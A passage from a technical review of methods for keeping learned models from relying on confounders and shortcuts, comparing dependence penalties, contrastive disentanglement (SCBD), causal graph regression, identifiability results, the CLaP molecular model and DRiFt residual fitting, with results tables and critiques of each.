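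The next table gives the AUROC on an inverted test set, where 95% of the examples had the combinations that were rare in training. It also gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicted the confounder from $z_1$ (from the single shared representation for the adversarial method). An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier detected no information about the confounder.

| Method | AUROC (%): digits | X-rays | Eye scans | Confounder read from $z_1$ (%): digits | X-rays | Eye scans |
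|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing only | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
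| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

Rebalancing accounts for much of the improvement. Without any penalty, it came within one point of the best method on the digits and X-rays. Adding distance correlation clearly helped only on the eye scans, where it raised the score from 90 to 98, though the rebalanced model's score there varied by 9 points between training runs. Distance correlation without rebalancing barely improved on ERM for the X-rays, where the mini-batches contained 50 images. MINE worked without rebalancing but took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

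Rebalancing alone also left much confounder information in $z_1$. The predictions were still good, because an output layer can ignore information it receives. With the MMD penalty, $z_1$ revealed the writing style 98% of the time after rebalancing, more than with no penalty. This fits the objection to MMD as a measure. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to the distribution of the features.

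The benefit depended on the strength of the confounding. For the digits, no method clearly beat ERM until more than 85% of the examples matched, and at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. For the X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%. Fluid is harder to recognise than a digit, so this fits the least-squares analysis, in which a noisy signal leads the model to use the context at moderate correlations. The adversarial method without rebalancing got worse on the X-rays above 90%.

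An earlier study by the same group, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), also tested the X-ray models on held-out images with the same confounding as the training set. The MINE penalty lowered the AUROC on these images from 98.5% to 93.8% but raised it from 45.8% to 87.7% on the inverted set. With distance correlation, the AUROC stayed almost unchanged on the images with the original confounding (98.3%) and rose only to 53.4% on the inverted set.

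The figures for leftover information need some caution because they come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which depends on distances. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) examined Chroma-VAE, which splits a representation into a core part and a shortcut part and classifies by nearest neighbours. Its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network, because the core part still contained the shortcut features on a smaller scale. A feature with a hundredth of the usual range hardly changes which neighbours are nearest, but a linear layer can multiply it by a hundred. The linear output layers of Müller and Berens did well on inverted data, so they evidently weren't relying on such a remnant, but a new output layer trained on the same $z_1$ with confounded data might rely on it.

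Pal and colleagues conclude that purifying the representation is the wrong aim. They keep all the features and, while training the classifier, add random noise to each one in proportion to its correlation with the label. In a linear regression with squared error, this noise would act as a ridge penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the feature's squared correlation with the target. The method needs no batch labels, but it assumes shortcut features correlate with the label more strongly than intrinsic ones do. In a solubility model, the best chemical descriptor may well have the highest correlation, and the noise would then suppress it most.

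None of these experiments involves regression, and every penalty in the table requires a label for the confounder. Müller and Berens also point out that a model can switch to another shortcut once it loses the first.

### Contrastive separation

Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, avoid both the adversary and the dependence estimate. Their method, SCBD, learns two embeddings, $z_c$ for the target and $z_s$ for the environment, and compares examples by how similar their embeddings are. Within a mini-batch, the probability of matching example $i$ with example $j$ is

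$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply similarity counts. One loss term raises this probability in $z_c$ for examples with the same class, which makes them cluster. Another does the same in $z_s$ for examples from the same environment. A third term, multiplied by $\alpha$, mixes the environments within $z_c$:

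$$L_{\text{inv}}=\Bigl|\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same environment}}\log p_{ij}-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other environments}}\log p_{ij}\Bigr|.$$

The formula sums log probabilities without dividing by the number of examples in each group, so it represents even mixing only when the two groups are about the same size. An optional decoder reconstructs the image from both embeddings but doesn't affect what they encode.

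Makino and colleagues tested SCBD on a version of Colored MNIST in which a shade of red or green predicts the digit perfectly during training, while all test digits are white. They also tested it on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue images from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital not seen in training. The table gives test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

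| Method | Colored MNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| DANN | 39.0% | 55.2% |
| IRM | 37.0% | 66.3% |
| SCBD, $\alpha=0$ | 25.5% | 61.9% |
| SCBD, $\alpha=192$ | 82.9% | 72.7% |

As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the unseen environments rose steadily, and accuracy on held-out data from the training environments fell by several percentage points. One would expect this trade-off if the invariance term removes features that are useful only in the training environments. Because of the trade-off, validation on data from those environments would have set $\alpha$ to zero, so Makino and colleagues left $\alpha$ out of their model selection. On Colored MNIST, however, they used such validation to choose the penalty weights of DANN and IRM, which puts those methods at a disadvantage.

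The trade-off did not appear on PACS or on VLCS, another image benchmark. Models that did better on familiar environments also did better on new ones, and raising $\alpha$ did not raise accuracy on new environments while lowering it on familiar ones. Makino and colleagues cite a study of 172 data sets, most of which showed this positive relation. They suggest that, before using the method, researchers train ERM with many settings and check whether, among the models that do well on familiar data, higher accuracy there goes with lower accuracy on a held-out environment.

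They also trained a version without $z_s$. Its results were similar on both data sets, although its test accuracy on Camelyon17 varied more between runs. Most of the benefit thus came from the invariance term. Although $z_s$ added little to accuracy, it can be useful for inspecting what the model treats as context. On Colored MNIST, exchanging $z_s$ between two images changed the colour of the reconstruction but not the digit.

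In a separate application, SCBD learned from 26 million images of cells with 5,050 genetic perturbations in 34 wells of laboratory plates. Its target embedding retained more information about related genes than CellProfiler, a standard set of hand-designed features, and less about the well. Such pooled screens mix many perturbations in each well, so well and target are only weakly related, and making the embedding invariant to the well removes little information about the target. In laboratories A and B, batch and target are strongly related, so invariance removes much more.

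SCBD can't be applied directly to regression, because its first loss term needs groups of examples with the same target. Sorting the targets into bins would create such groups, but it would treat values on either side of a boundary as unrelated.

### Causal graph regression

*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a split designed for numerical targets. The input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Small networks assign each atom and bond a soft mask value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the graph by these masks gives a "causal" subgraph $C$, and the remainder is the confounding subgraph $S$. An atom with a mask value of 0.7 belongs 70% to $C$ and 30% to $S$. Two graph networks with shared parameters turn the subgraphs into representations $H_c$ and $H_s$, and separate output layers predict the target from each.

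Earlier methods of this type assume that the confounding subgraph can't predict the target. Yin and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Molecular weight, for example, doesn't cause toxicity but correlates strongly with it. If the objective allows only $C$ to predict, everything predictive ends up in $C$, including the shortcut. Their objective therefore rewards both parts for predicting:

$$-I(C;Y)+\alpha\,I(C;G)-\beta\,I(S;Y),$$

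where $I$ is mutual information and $G$ is the whole graph. Under Gaussian assumptions with fixed variance, this becomes a practical loss with three terms: the squared error of the prediction from $C$, a penalty on the squared size of $C$'s representation, and $\beta$ times the squared error of the prediction from $S$.

A further loss recombines the parts at random. It adds the causal representation of molecule $i$ to the confounding representation of another molecule $j$,

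$$H_{\text{mix},ij}=H_{c,i}+H_{s,j},$$

and trains the network so that this mixture resembles the representation of the original molecule $i$ more than those of other molecules in the mini-batch. Methods for classification usually require the mixture to have the same label as $i$. Yin and colleagues argue that this can force the network to discard all confounding information, which defeats the purpose of separating it. Their contrastive version doesn't use the target, so it works for continuous values.

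The argument against useless confounders is sound, since a feature with no predictive power would never become a shortcut. But allowing $S$ to predict the target doesn't remove the shortcut from $C$. Both parts are trained to predict the same number, and only $C$ is penalised for size, so a compact shortcut in $C$ can satisfy the objective as well as a compact piece of chemistry can. Recombination doesn't remove it either, because if $C$ contained laboratory A's favourite scaffold (a molecule's core structure), adding another molecule's $H_s$ would leave that scaffold in place. The loss includes no batch labels, so Lin and colleagues' theorem on pooled data applies, and the name "causal" assumes that the masks happen to divide the graph in the right place.

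The main test was GOOD-ZINC, a molecular benchmark whose target is a solubility score. Its test sets contain unfamiliar scaffolds or molecule sizes. Under covariate shift, the molecules change while their relation to the target stays the same. Under concept shift, spurious correlations from training no longer hold, which is closer to the problem of batch context. The table gives mean absolute errors.

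| Shift | ERM, familiar data | Yin and colleagues, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | Yin and colleagues, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, covariate | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.166 | 0.105 |
| Scaffold, concept | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.125 | 0.052 |
| Size, covariate | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Size, concept | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.141 | 0.058 |

The method reduced the error by 36% to 59% on shifted data and by 44% to 62% on familiar data. Removing a useful shortcut should normally leave the error on familiar data unchanged or raise it, as it did with MINE and SCBD. The similar drop on both kinds of data suggests that much of the gain comes from better prediction in general, perhaps because of the model's masks or additional training signals.

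On three data sets of chemical reactions, the improvement was much smaller. The method had a lower error than ERM in seven of ten shifted tests, by up to 12%. In the five tests with a concept shift, its error ranged from 4% better to 1% worse. Yin and colleagues also tested their two ideas separately on GOOD-Motif, a classification task with artificial graphs, and each gave better accuracy on shifted data than the usual alternative. That supports the design as a way of training graph networks, but it doesn't show that the masks find the causes of a molecule's properties.

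### When a split is identifiable

A low loss doesn't guarantee that $z_1$ contains the intrinsic signal. If a binary target and its context always agree in training, swapping the contents of $z_1$ and $z_2$ changes none of the terms in the loss. Even if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, each can still be a mixture of both signals. For example, if $c$ and $q$ are independent standard normal signals, then $(c+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-q)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and standard normal, although each contains both $c$ and $q$.

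Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same features, up to a simple transformation $h$ such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if those features match the variables $u$ that generated the data. For two trained encoders $f$ and $f'$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the conditions are

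$$\|f-h\circ f'\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{(statistical)},\qquad \|h\circ f-u\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{(structural)}.$$

A model that learns the same shortcut in every training run meets the first condition but can fail the second, so agreement between five runs is not evidence that a split is correct.

Their first theorem applies to networks whose final outputs are identifiable, such as a regression model that reaches the lowest possible squared error. The features inside such a network are the same in every run up to a rotation, reflection or shift, within a tolerance proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. Here $1+L$ limits how much the rest of the network locally stretches or shrinks distances between features, so if it preserves those distances exactly, both $L$ and the tolerance are zero.

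Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. It first whitens the features, then rotates them until they are as independent and non-Gaussian as possible. This leaves only their order and signs undetermined. In pairs of separately trained networks, ICA improved agreement by 25% to 59% as much as a rotation fitted directly to both networks did.

Structural identifiability requires more assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove it for encoder-decoder models that reconstruct their input perfectly, when the true variables are independent and non-Gaussian and the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances. Confounding violates the independence assumption. In the pooled solubility data, laboratory and log S have a correlation of 0.89, so a method that looks for independent components can't be expected to recover these two. Nelson and colleagues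 also note that the condition on distances is hard to check. Even where the theorem holds, someone has to decide which components are context, because ICA doesn't label them.

They tested the procedure on OpenPhenom, a large network trained on microscope images of cells. The task was to tell genetically perturbed cells from controls, with 20% of the plates held out in each round. Averaged over six genes, the AUROC on unseen plates was 0.690 with the original features, 0.717 after whitening, and 0.733 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.703. The gain from ICA was consistent across the genes, but more than half of the total improvement came from whitening.

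A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so ICA can't have deleted the plate effects. ICA helped because the classifier used decision trees, which split on one feature at a time and work better when the relevant information is concentrated in a few features. Unpenalised linear regression would make the same predictions before and after the rotation. The result is useful for plate data with controls, and ICA didn't need plate labels to find the components. But the result doesn't show that the method separates signal from context when the two are strongly correlated.

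Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, ran another test on a physical system with known causes, a light tunnel in which a lamp shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. Five settings determine each image: the red, green and blue brightness and the two polariser angles. The researchers tried three methods from causal representation learning, the field that aims to recover underlying variables like these from raw data. Each method has a theoretical guarantee, and the researchers chose the settings to satisfy that guarantee's assumptions about the underlying variables.

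All three failed to recover the settings consistently. The first is a contrastive method that compares data from before and after interventions on each variable. Its recovered variables had an average correlation with the true ones of 0.29 on real images and 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator, so ordinary camera and lamp noise was probably enough to make it fail. The second method looks for what several measurements have in common. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors, but not the polariser angles, even when one of the measurements was an almost exact reading of the angle. A supervised network with the same architecture could read the angles from the images. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences with known interventions and did almost as badly on simulated images as on real ones.

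Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good training settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods, but they can't rule out poor optimisation as the cause of the second and third failures. The three methods also try to separate several variables from each other, which is harder than splitting a representation in two. Their failure therefore isn't direct evidence against SCBD or distance correlation. It does show that a proof of identifiability, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, is a poor guide to what a trained network will recover from a real instrument.

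## Predicting with a causal branch and a residual branch

Some models predict two numbers and add them to get the final answer. CLaP (Causal Layerwise Peeling), Li and colleagues' model, trains a "causal" branch to predict the target and a context branch to predict the remaining error. Other methods first fit a model of the shortcut, then train the main model on what the shortcut leaves unexplained, and drop the shortcut model when making predictions.

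### How CLaP builds its two outputs

CLaP receives a molecule in up to three forms: a graph of atoms and bonds, a three-dimensional structure and, for peptides, a text notation for their building blocks. A separate network encodes each form. The encoded molecule passes through $L=5$ "causal blocks". In each block, a small network gives every atom a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, much like the masks in causal graph regression. A share $\alpha$ of the atom's features goes to the causal branch and the rest to the context branch. The block merges the three forms, using weights that it computes for each molecule, and reduces the causal branch to one number, $c^{(\ell)}$, and the context branch to another, $t^{(\ell)}$. Only the causal features continue to the next block, where new gates remove more context.

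The final prediction adds the last causal output to the context outputs of all the blocks:

$$\hat y=c^{(L)}+t,\qquad t=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}t^{(\ell)} .$$

Training uses four losses. Here $\text{corr}_\ell$ is the correlation between $c^{(\ell)}$ and the target within one mini-batch, and an overline denotes the average over that mini-batch.

$$L_{\text{corr}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\text{corr}_\ell-\rho_\ell)^2,\qquad L_{\text{mono}}=\frac1{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\max(0,\ \text{corr}_\ell-\text{corr}_{\ell+1}),$$

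$$L_{\text{ctx}}=\overline{\bigl(t-(y-\operatorname{sg}[c^{(L)}])\bigr)^2},\qquad L_{\text{pred}}=\overline{\bigl(c^{(L)}+t-y\bigr)^2}.$$

The target correlation $\rho_\ell$ rises evenly from 0.5 in the first block to 0.8 in the fifth. $L_{\text{mono}}$ penalises any block whose correlation is lower than that of the block before it. The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ stops the gradient, so training treats $c^{(L)}$ as fixed when it computes updates from $L_{\text{ctx}}$. The total loss is the weighted sum of the four losses, with weight 0.5 on $L_{\text{mono}}$ and 1 on the others.

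Prediction errors still change the causal output, although Li and colleagues use the stopped gradient to keep residual errors from affecting the causal branch. $L_{\text{ctx}}$ and $L_{\text{pred}}$ always have the same value, because $t-(y-c)$ equals $c+t-y$, and $L_{\text{pred}}$ has no stopped gradient. The context output just receives twice as much gradient from these errors as the causal output does, which affects how fast each branch learns but not what it can learn.

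These two losses also depend only on the sum of the branches. Adding any function of the molecule to $c^{(L)}$ and subtracting it from $t$ leaves both losses unchanged, so only the correlation losses determine how the prediction is divided between the branches. In the solubility example, an output that only identifies the laboratory has a correlation of 0.89 with log S. In the last block, where the target correlation is 0.8, its penalty is about 0.009 before averaging over the blocks. An output equal to the true log S has a correlation of 1 and a penalty of 0.04. The branch called "causal" is therefore penalized less for identifying the laboratory than for predicting log S perfectly. The context branch could then supply the chemistry without making the total prediction less accurate.

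*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMIB, a model that judges sentiment, humour and sarcasm from speech, text and video. Unlike CLaP, CaMIB trains its second branch, the shortcut branch, to be uninformative. In regression, this means training the branch's predictions to match a fixed normal distribution with mean zero. CaMIB is also trained to predict the right answer after shortcut features from other examples are added to the causal features. This discourages reliance on the shortcut branch. But a real shortcut predicts the target in training, so preventing the shortcut branch from predicting the target can push the shortcut into the causal branch. CLaP's residual branch has room for a predictive shortcut.

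### The batch-wise invariance principle

The correlation targets rest on what Li and colleagues call batch-wise invariance. As the make-up of the mini-batches changes, they argue, only an intrinsic signal keeps a stable correlation with the target. For a prediction $s=a\,c+b\,q$, they require $\operatorname{Corr}_e(s,y)\approx\rho$ in every mini-batch $e$, and they make three assumptions:

$$\begin{aligned}
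&\text{A1: } \operatorname{Corr}_e(c,y)=\kappa \text{ in every mini-batch;}\\
&\text{A2: } \operatorname{Corr}_e(q,y)=\alpha_e \text{ varies between mini-batches;}\\
&\text{A3: the variances of } c \text{ and } q \text{ stay away from zero.}
\end{aligned}$$

Let $A_e$ and $B_e$ be $a$ and $b$ multiplied by the standard deviations of $c$ and $q$, and let $r_e$ be the correlation between $c$ and $q$. Then

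$$\operatorname{Corr}_e(s,y)=\frac{A_e\kappa+B_e\alpha_e}{D_e},\qquad D_e=\sqrt{A_e^2+B_e^2+2A_eB_er_e}.$$

Two mini-batches that differ only in $\alpha_e$ have the same $A$, $B$ and $D$, so their correlations differ by $(B/D)(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$. If the correlations must be equal, $B$ must be zero, and since $q$ varies, $b$ must be zero too.

The algebra is correct, and the idea resembles invariance methods that compare regression weights between environments. The problem is that $e$ indexes randomly shuffled mini-batches.

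### What random mini-batches can reveal

Random mini-batches are drawn from the same distribution, so the correlation between the context and the target varies across batches only because of sampling noise. The correlation between the intrinsic signal and the target varies for the same reason, which contradicts A1 unless the signal determines the target exactly.

For normally distributed data, the sample correlation of a feature with true correlation $r$ has a standard deviation of about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{B-1}$ in mini-batches of $B$ examples. The published CLaP models used mini-batches of 16. The illustrative calculation below compares a moderately predictive intrinsic feature with a strongly predictive spurious one.

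| Feature | Correlation with target | Standard deviation, $B=16$ | Standard deviation, $B=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.135 |
| Spurious | 0.8 | 0.093 | 0.065 |

The spurious feature looks about twice as steady. Across random mini-batches, stability is a sign of a strong correlation, whatever produces it.

The training loss has the same blind spot. Averaged over random mini-batches, the penalty for a prediction whose correlation in the pooled data is $r$ is approximately

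$$(r-\rho)^2+\frac{(1-r^2)^2}{B-1}.$$

Two predictions with the same $r$ therefore receive the same penalty, even if one uses chemistry and the other uses house style. Reshuffling the data for more epochs only gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. *ZIN* proves that no method given only pooled inputs and targets can, in general, distinguish the two cases.

### Filling each mini-batch from one laboratory

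The principle would meaningfully constrain the causal branch if each mini-batch came from a single acquisition batch. Recognising the laboratory would no longer raise the correlation, because adding a constant to all the values doesn't change it. The laboratory-recognising rule gives every compound from A the same number, so its correlation is undefined within a mini-batch from A. The causal branch would have to follow differences between compounds within a laboratory, as a model does after centring, and the context branch could learn the laboratory averages. A context feature with a correlation of 0.8 in one laboratory and −0.2 in another would also show up as unstable.

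Correlation is still a poor test of stability between laboratories, because it depends on the range of compounds each one measures. Suppose $y=c+\text{noise}$ in every laboratory, with noise of variance 1. The correlation between $c$ and $y$ is 0.71 in a laboratory where $c$ has variance 1 and 0.89 in one where it has variance 4, although the slope is 1 in both. A perfectly intrinsic signal thus violates A1, and a model could lower its loss by adding context to even out the correlations. Comparing prediction errors between laboratories, as Peters and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

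### When the target correlation forces context in

Even if the mini-batches were true environments, the argument for $b=0$ would depend on the choice of $\rho$. Li and colleagues prove that a target above $\kappa$ forces the model to use context. For a small weight $b$,

$$\operatorname{Corr}_e(s,y)\approx\kappa+b\,\Gamma_e,\qquad \Gamma_e=\frac{\sigma_{q,e}}{|A_e|}(\alpha_e-\kappa r_e),$$

where $\sigma_{q,e}$ is the standard deviation of $q$. The weight that brings the correlations closest to the target is then

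$$b^*\approx(\rho-\kappa)\,\frac{\sum_e\Gamma_e}{\sum_e\Gamma_e^2}.$$

The weight on context, $b$, grows in proportion to the gap between the desired correlation and the correlation the intrinsic signal can achieve alone. For example, suppose the signal and the context are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and their correlations with the target are 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. With $a=1$ and a desired correlation of 0.7, the formula gives $b=0.2$, while the exact solution is 0.24.

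The proof covers only targets that are too high, but the formula also gives a nonzero weight $b$ when the target is too low, because the model must then add something that dilutes its correlation. In this linear account, $b$ is zero only when $\rho$ equals $\kappa$, and nobody knows $\kappa$ in advance. CLaP sets five different targets, and at most one of them can equal a given $\kappa$. A real network can use a different causal feature in each block, so the linear formula is only a guide to its behaviour.

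On CycPeptMPDB, a collection of cyclic peptides with measured membrane permeability, the mean absolute error was 0.313 with a final target of 0.6, 0.316 with 0.7, 0.306 with 0.8 and 0.313 with 0.9. Li and colleagues attribute the higher errors at 0.6 and 0.7 to low targets not pushing the causal branch hard enough, so that some context stays in it. They attribute the rise at 0.9 to leaking context. That rise fits their proof, but the test peptides came from a random split, where a useful shortcut would normally lower the error.

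### Results on nine data sets

Li and colleagues compared CLaP with seven other models on nine molecular data sets. They randomly divided each of the first four data sets in the table into training and test molecules. In the other five, the test molecules had scaffolds not found in the training molecules. The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over five runs, and each data set has its own unit.

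| Data set | Best outside model | CLaP without the split | CLaP without the context branch | Full CLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility) | 0.466 | 0.509 | 0.473 | 0.446 |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 0.768 | 1.286 | 1.075 | 0.702 |
| Lipo (fat solubility) | 0.433 | 0.515 | 0.582 | 0.467 |
| CycPeptMPDB | 0.349 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Half Life | 0.886 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.783 |
| Hepatocyte (liver clearance) | 0.984 | 1.057 | 1.033 | 0.952 |
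| Microsome (liver clearance) | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.722 |
| Solubility | 0.699 | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| Toxicity | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

The full model, a molecular property predictor, had the lowest error on seven of the nine data sets. In the ablations, removing the split between the causal and residual branches raised the error from 0.722 to 0.791 on Microsome and from 0.783 to 0.830 on Half Life.

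However, the unsplit model also beat every outside model on both of those data sets and on CycPeptMPDB and Toxicity. It is an ordinary regression model with the same encoders and the same three forms of input as CLaP, while the outside models use one or two forms. Part of CLaP's lead over them therefore does not come from separating causes from context.

Compared with the unsplit model, the full model reduced the error by 2% to 45% on the random splits but by only 2% to 10% on the scaffold splits. This is also unlike what one would expect from removing shortcuts, which should help more when the test molecules differ from the training molecules. The 45% comes from FreeSolv, which has only 642 molecules, so it may be partly due to chance.

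Removing only the context branch raised the error on all five scaffold splits. This suggests that much of what CLaP labels as context is useful chemistry that carries over to new scaffolds. If the branch had learned shortcuts that fail there, removing it should have lowered the error.

The squared errors on Half Life are less favourable to the design. The full model's mean squared error was 1.154, and removing the context branch left it unchanged to three decimals. Removing the correlation loss lowered it slightly, to 1.138. Only removing the whole split clearly raised it, to 1.206.

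The benefit also depends on tuning. On CycPeptMPDB, Li and colleagues report seven combinations of depth and final target, and only the chosen one, with five blocks and a final target of 0.8, had a lower mean absolute error than the unsplit model's 0.312. With three, seven or nine blocks, the error was between 0.327 and 0.330. On ESOL, removing only the monotonicity penalty raised the error to 0.569, which is higher than the error without the split. This is odd because the targets already rise from block to block, and the penalty is zero whenever the blocks meet them. Either the trained blocks miss their targets by a wide margin or the results vary a great deal between runs.

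All nine tests use random or scaffold splits. Neither holds out a laboratory, so the results don't show how CLaP handles the context of a new acquisition batch.

### The two causal tests

Li and colleagues also ran two tests of whether the branches behave as intended. In one, the re-batching test, they regrouped the same test molecules into mini-batches of 8, 16 or 32, with and without shuffling, and computed the correlation between the causal output and the target over the whole test set. The correlation hardly changed, and they regard this as direct evidence of invariance.

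A trained network normally computes each prediction from one molecule alone, so regrouping the molecules can't change it. Even the laboratory-recognising rule would therefore pass this test perfectly. The exception is a network with layers that mix examples, such as batch normalisation using the current mini-batch's averages. Without such layers, small deviations could come only from randomness or rounding in the computation, though Li and colleagues attribute the ones they saw to context such as scaffold composition.

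The scaffold test is more informative. Li and colleagues grouped the test molecules by scaffold, kept groups of at least five, and averaged both outputs and the target within each group. The target averages correlated strongly with the context averages and weakly with the causal averages. They conclude that CLaP correctly sends environmental effects to the context branch.

But a scaffold is part of the molecule. A large greasy ring system lowers solubility in every laboratory, so a branch that captures this effect is capturing intrinsic signal rather than a shortcut. This would explain why dropping the context branch hurt predictions on new scaffolds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that solubility can depend on the scaffold as well as on the groups attached to it. The choice of scaffold also reflects a chemist's habits, so some of the association between scaffold and target may be spurious.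 Separating the intrinsic effect from the spurious association would require molecules with the same scaffold from different research programmes.

The gates also produce maps of which atoms the model sends to the causal branch. On ESOL, these maps highlight polar nitro groups, which fits chemical intuition. The maps can help spot absurd behaviour, but they can't confirm a cause, because a chemist's preferred building block may also plausibly influence solubility.

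### Why the residual proof covers only the training distribution

Li and colleagues prove that adding the context branch can't raise the expected squared error if that branch is trained to completion. With the causal output $c$ held fixed, the best residual output is $t^*(x)=\mathbb E[y-c\mid x]$, and adding it lowers the error by $\mathbb E[t^*(x)^2]$. Both expectations are over the training distribution.

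On data from another distribution, marked with a prime, adding $t$ changes the mean squared error by

$$\mathbb E'[t^2]-2\,\mathbb E'[t\,(y-c)].$$

The context branch therefore helps only if the slope of the new residuals on $t$, $\mathbb E'[t(y-c)]/\mathbb E'[t^2]$, is greater than one half. In training, this slope is exactly 1 for the best $t$.

In the solubility example, adding the residual branch makes predictions worse after the laboratories swap projects. Let the descriptor $z$ again equal the true log S plus noise of variance 0.5, and let the molecule's structure reveal the laboratory. The best prediction can be divided into a causal branch, $c=0.667z-1$, and a residual branch, $t$, which is 0.667 for molecules in A's style and −0.667 for those in B's. The causal branch alone has a mean squared error of 0.78, and the sum of the two branches has 0.33. After the swap, the causal branch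 still has 0.78, but the sum rises to 2.11, because regressing the target minus $c$ on $t$ now gives a slope of −1.

CLaP always predicts with the sum of its two branches. That sum has the lowest possible training error when it equals $\mathbb E[y\mid x]$, which ERM would also learn with enough data. Even a causal branch with $b=0$ would not protect the final prediction, because the context branch can add back everything the causal branch leaves out.

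### Fitting the shortcut first

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) reverse the order. Their method, DRiFt, first trains a biased model on features that shouldn't be enough to solve the task. It then freezes this model and trains the main model so that the sum of their scores gives the correct prediction. At test time, the main model predicts alone.

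The task is to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to predict implication when the sentences share many words. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), which also combines a main model with a bias-only model, notes that such features are essential to the task and can't simply be ignored. Subtracting the bias-only model's contribution discourages the main model from relearning the word-overlap rule while leaving the words in the input.

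He et al. trained the language model BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on HANS, whose pairs share most of their words. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the HANS pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second. Each of the three HANS columns covers a different type of overlap between the sentences.

| Training of BERT | MNLI accuracy | HANS: same words | HANS: subsequence | HANS: clause |
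|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| After a model of the second sentence only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| After a bag-of-words model | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| After a model of hand-made overlap features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

Accuracy improves greatly on HANS and drops slightly on MNLI. The hand-made features target word overlap directly, and they gave the best results in two of the three HANS columns. But the largest gain in the third column came from using a biased model that was given only the second sentence and so had no information about overlap. The main BERT model also trained for eight passes through the data instead of four. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training or from a general focus on hard examples.

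The method fails when the biased model contains useful signal. A bag-of-words model captures much of a sentence's meaning, and when a simpler main model was trained on what the bag-of-words model left over, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. The method also fails when the bias covers every example. He and colleagues inserted a word that revealed the correct label into a share of the training sentences. When 90% of the sentences had this word, ordinary models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, while DRiFt lost about 5 at most. When all of them had it, the biased model was right every time, so the main model received no gradient and learned nothing.

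The recipe needs a change before it suits regression. He and colleagues assume that the biased features $b(x)$ and the remaining features $g(x)$ are independent once the label is known. Then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid b(x))\;p(g(x)\mid y),$$

and adding scores in a classifier multiplies probabilities. The main model can therefore learn the factor for $g(x)$, which doesn't depend on the biased features.

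Adding predictions under squared error has no such property. In the solubility example, the biased model predicts the laboratory's mean $m$, and a flexible main model learns the remainder, $0.667(z-m)$. The main model therefore learns to rely on house style with the opposite sign from the biased model. For a molecule with $z=-3$, it gives −1.33 if the molecule has A's style and +1.33 if it has B's.

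Multiplying two normal distributions for the target would restore the original logic. If the biased model has a mean of $m$ and a variance of 1, the main model must have a mean of $z$ and a variance of 0.5. The main model's mean doesn't depend on the laboratory, and its mean squared error is 0.5 before and after the swap. This calculation assumes normal data and the same measurement noise in both laboratories.

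### Bias-first fitting in genomics

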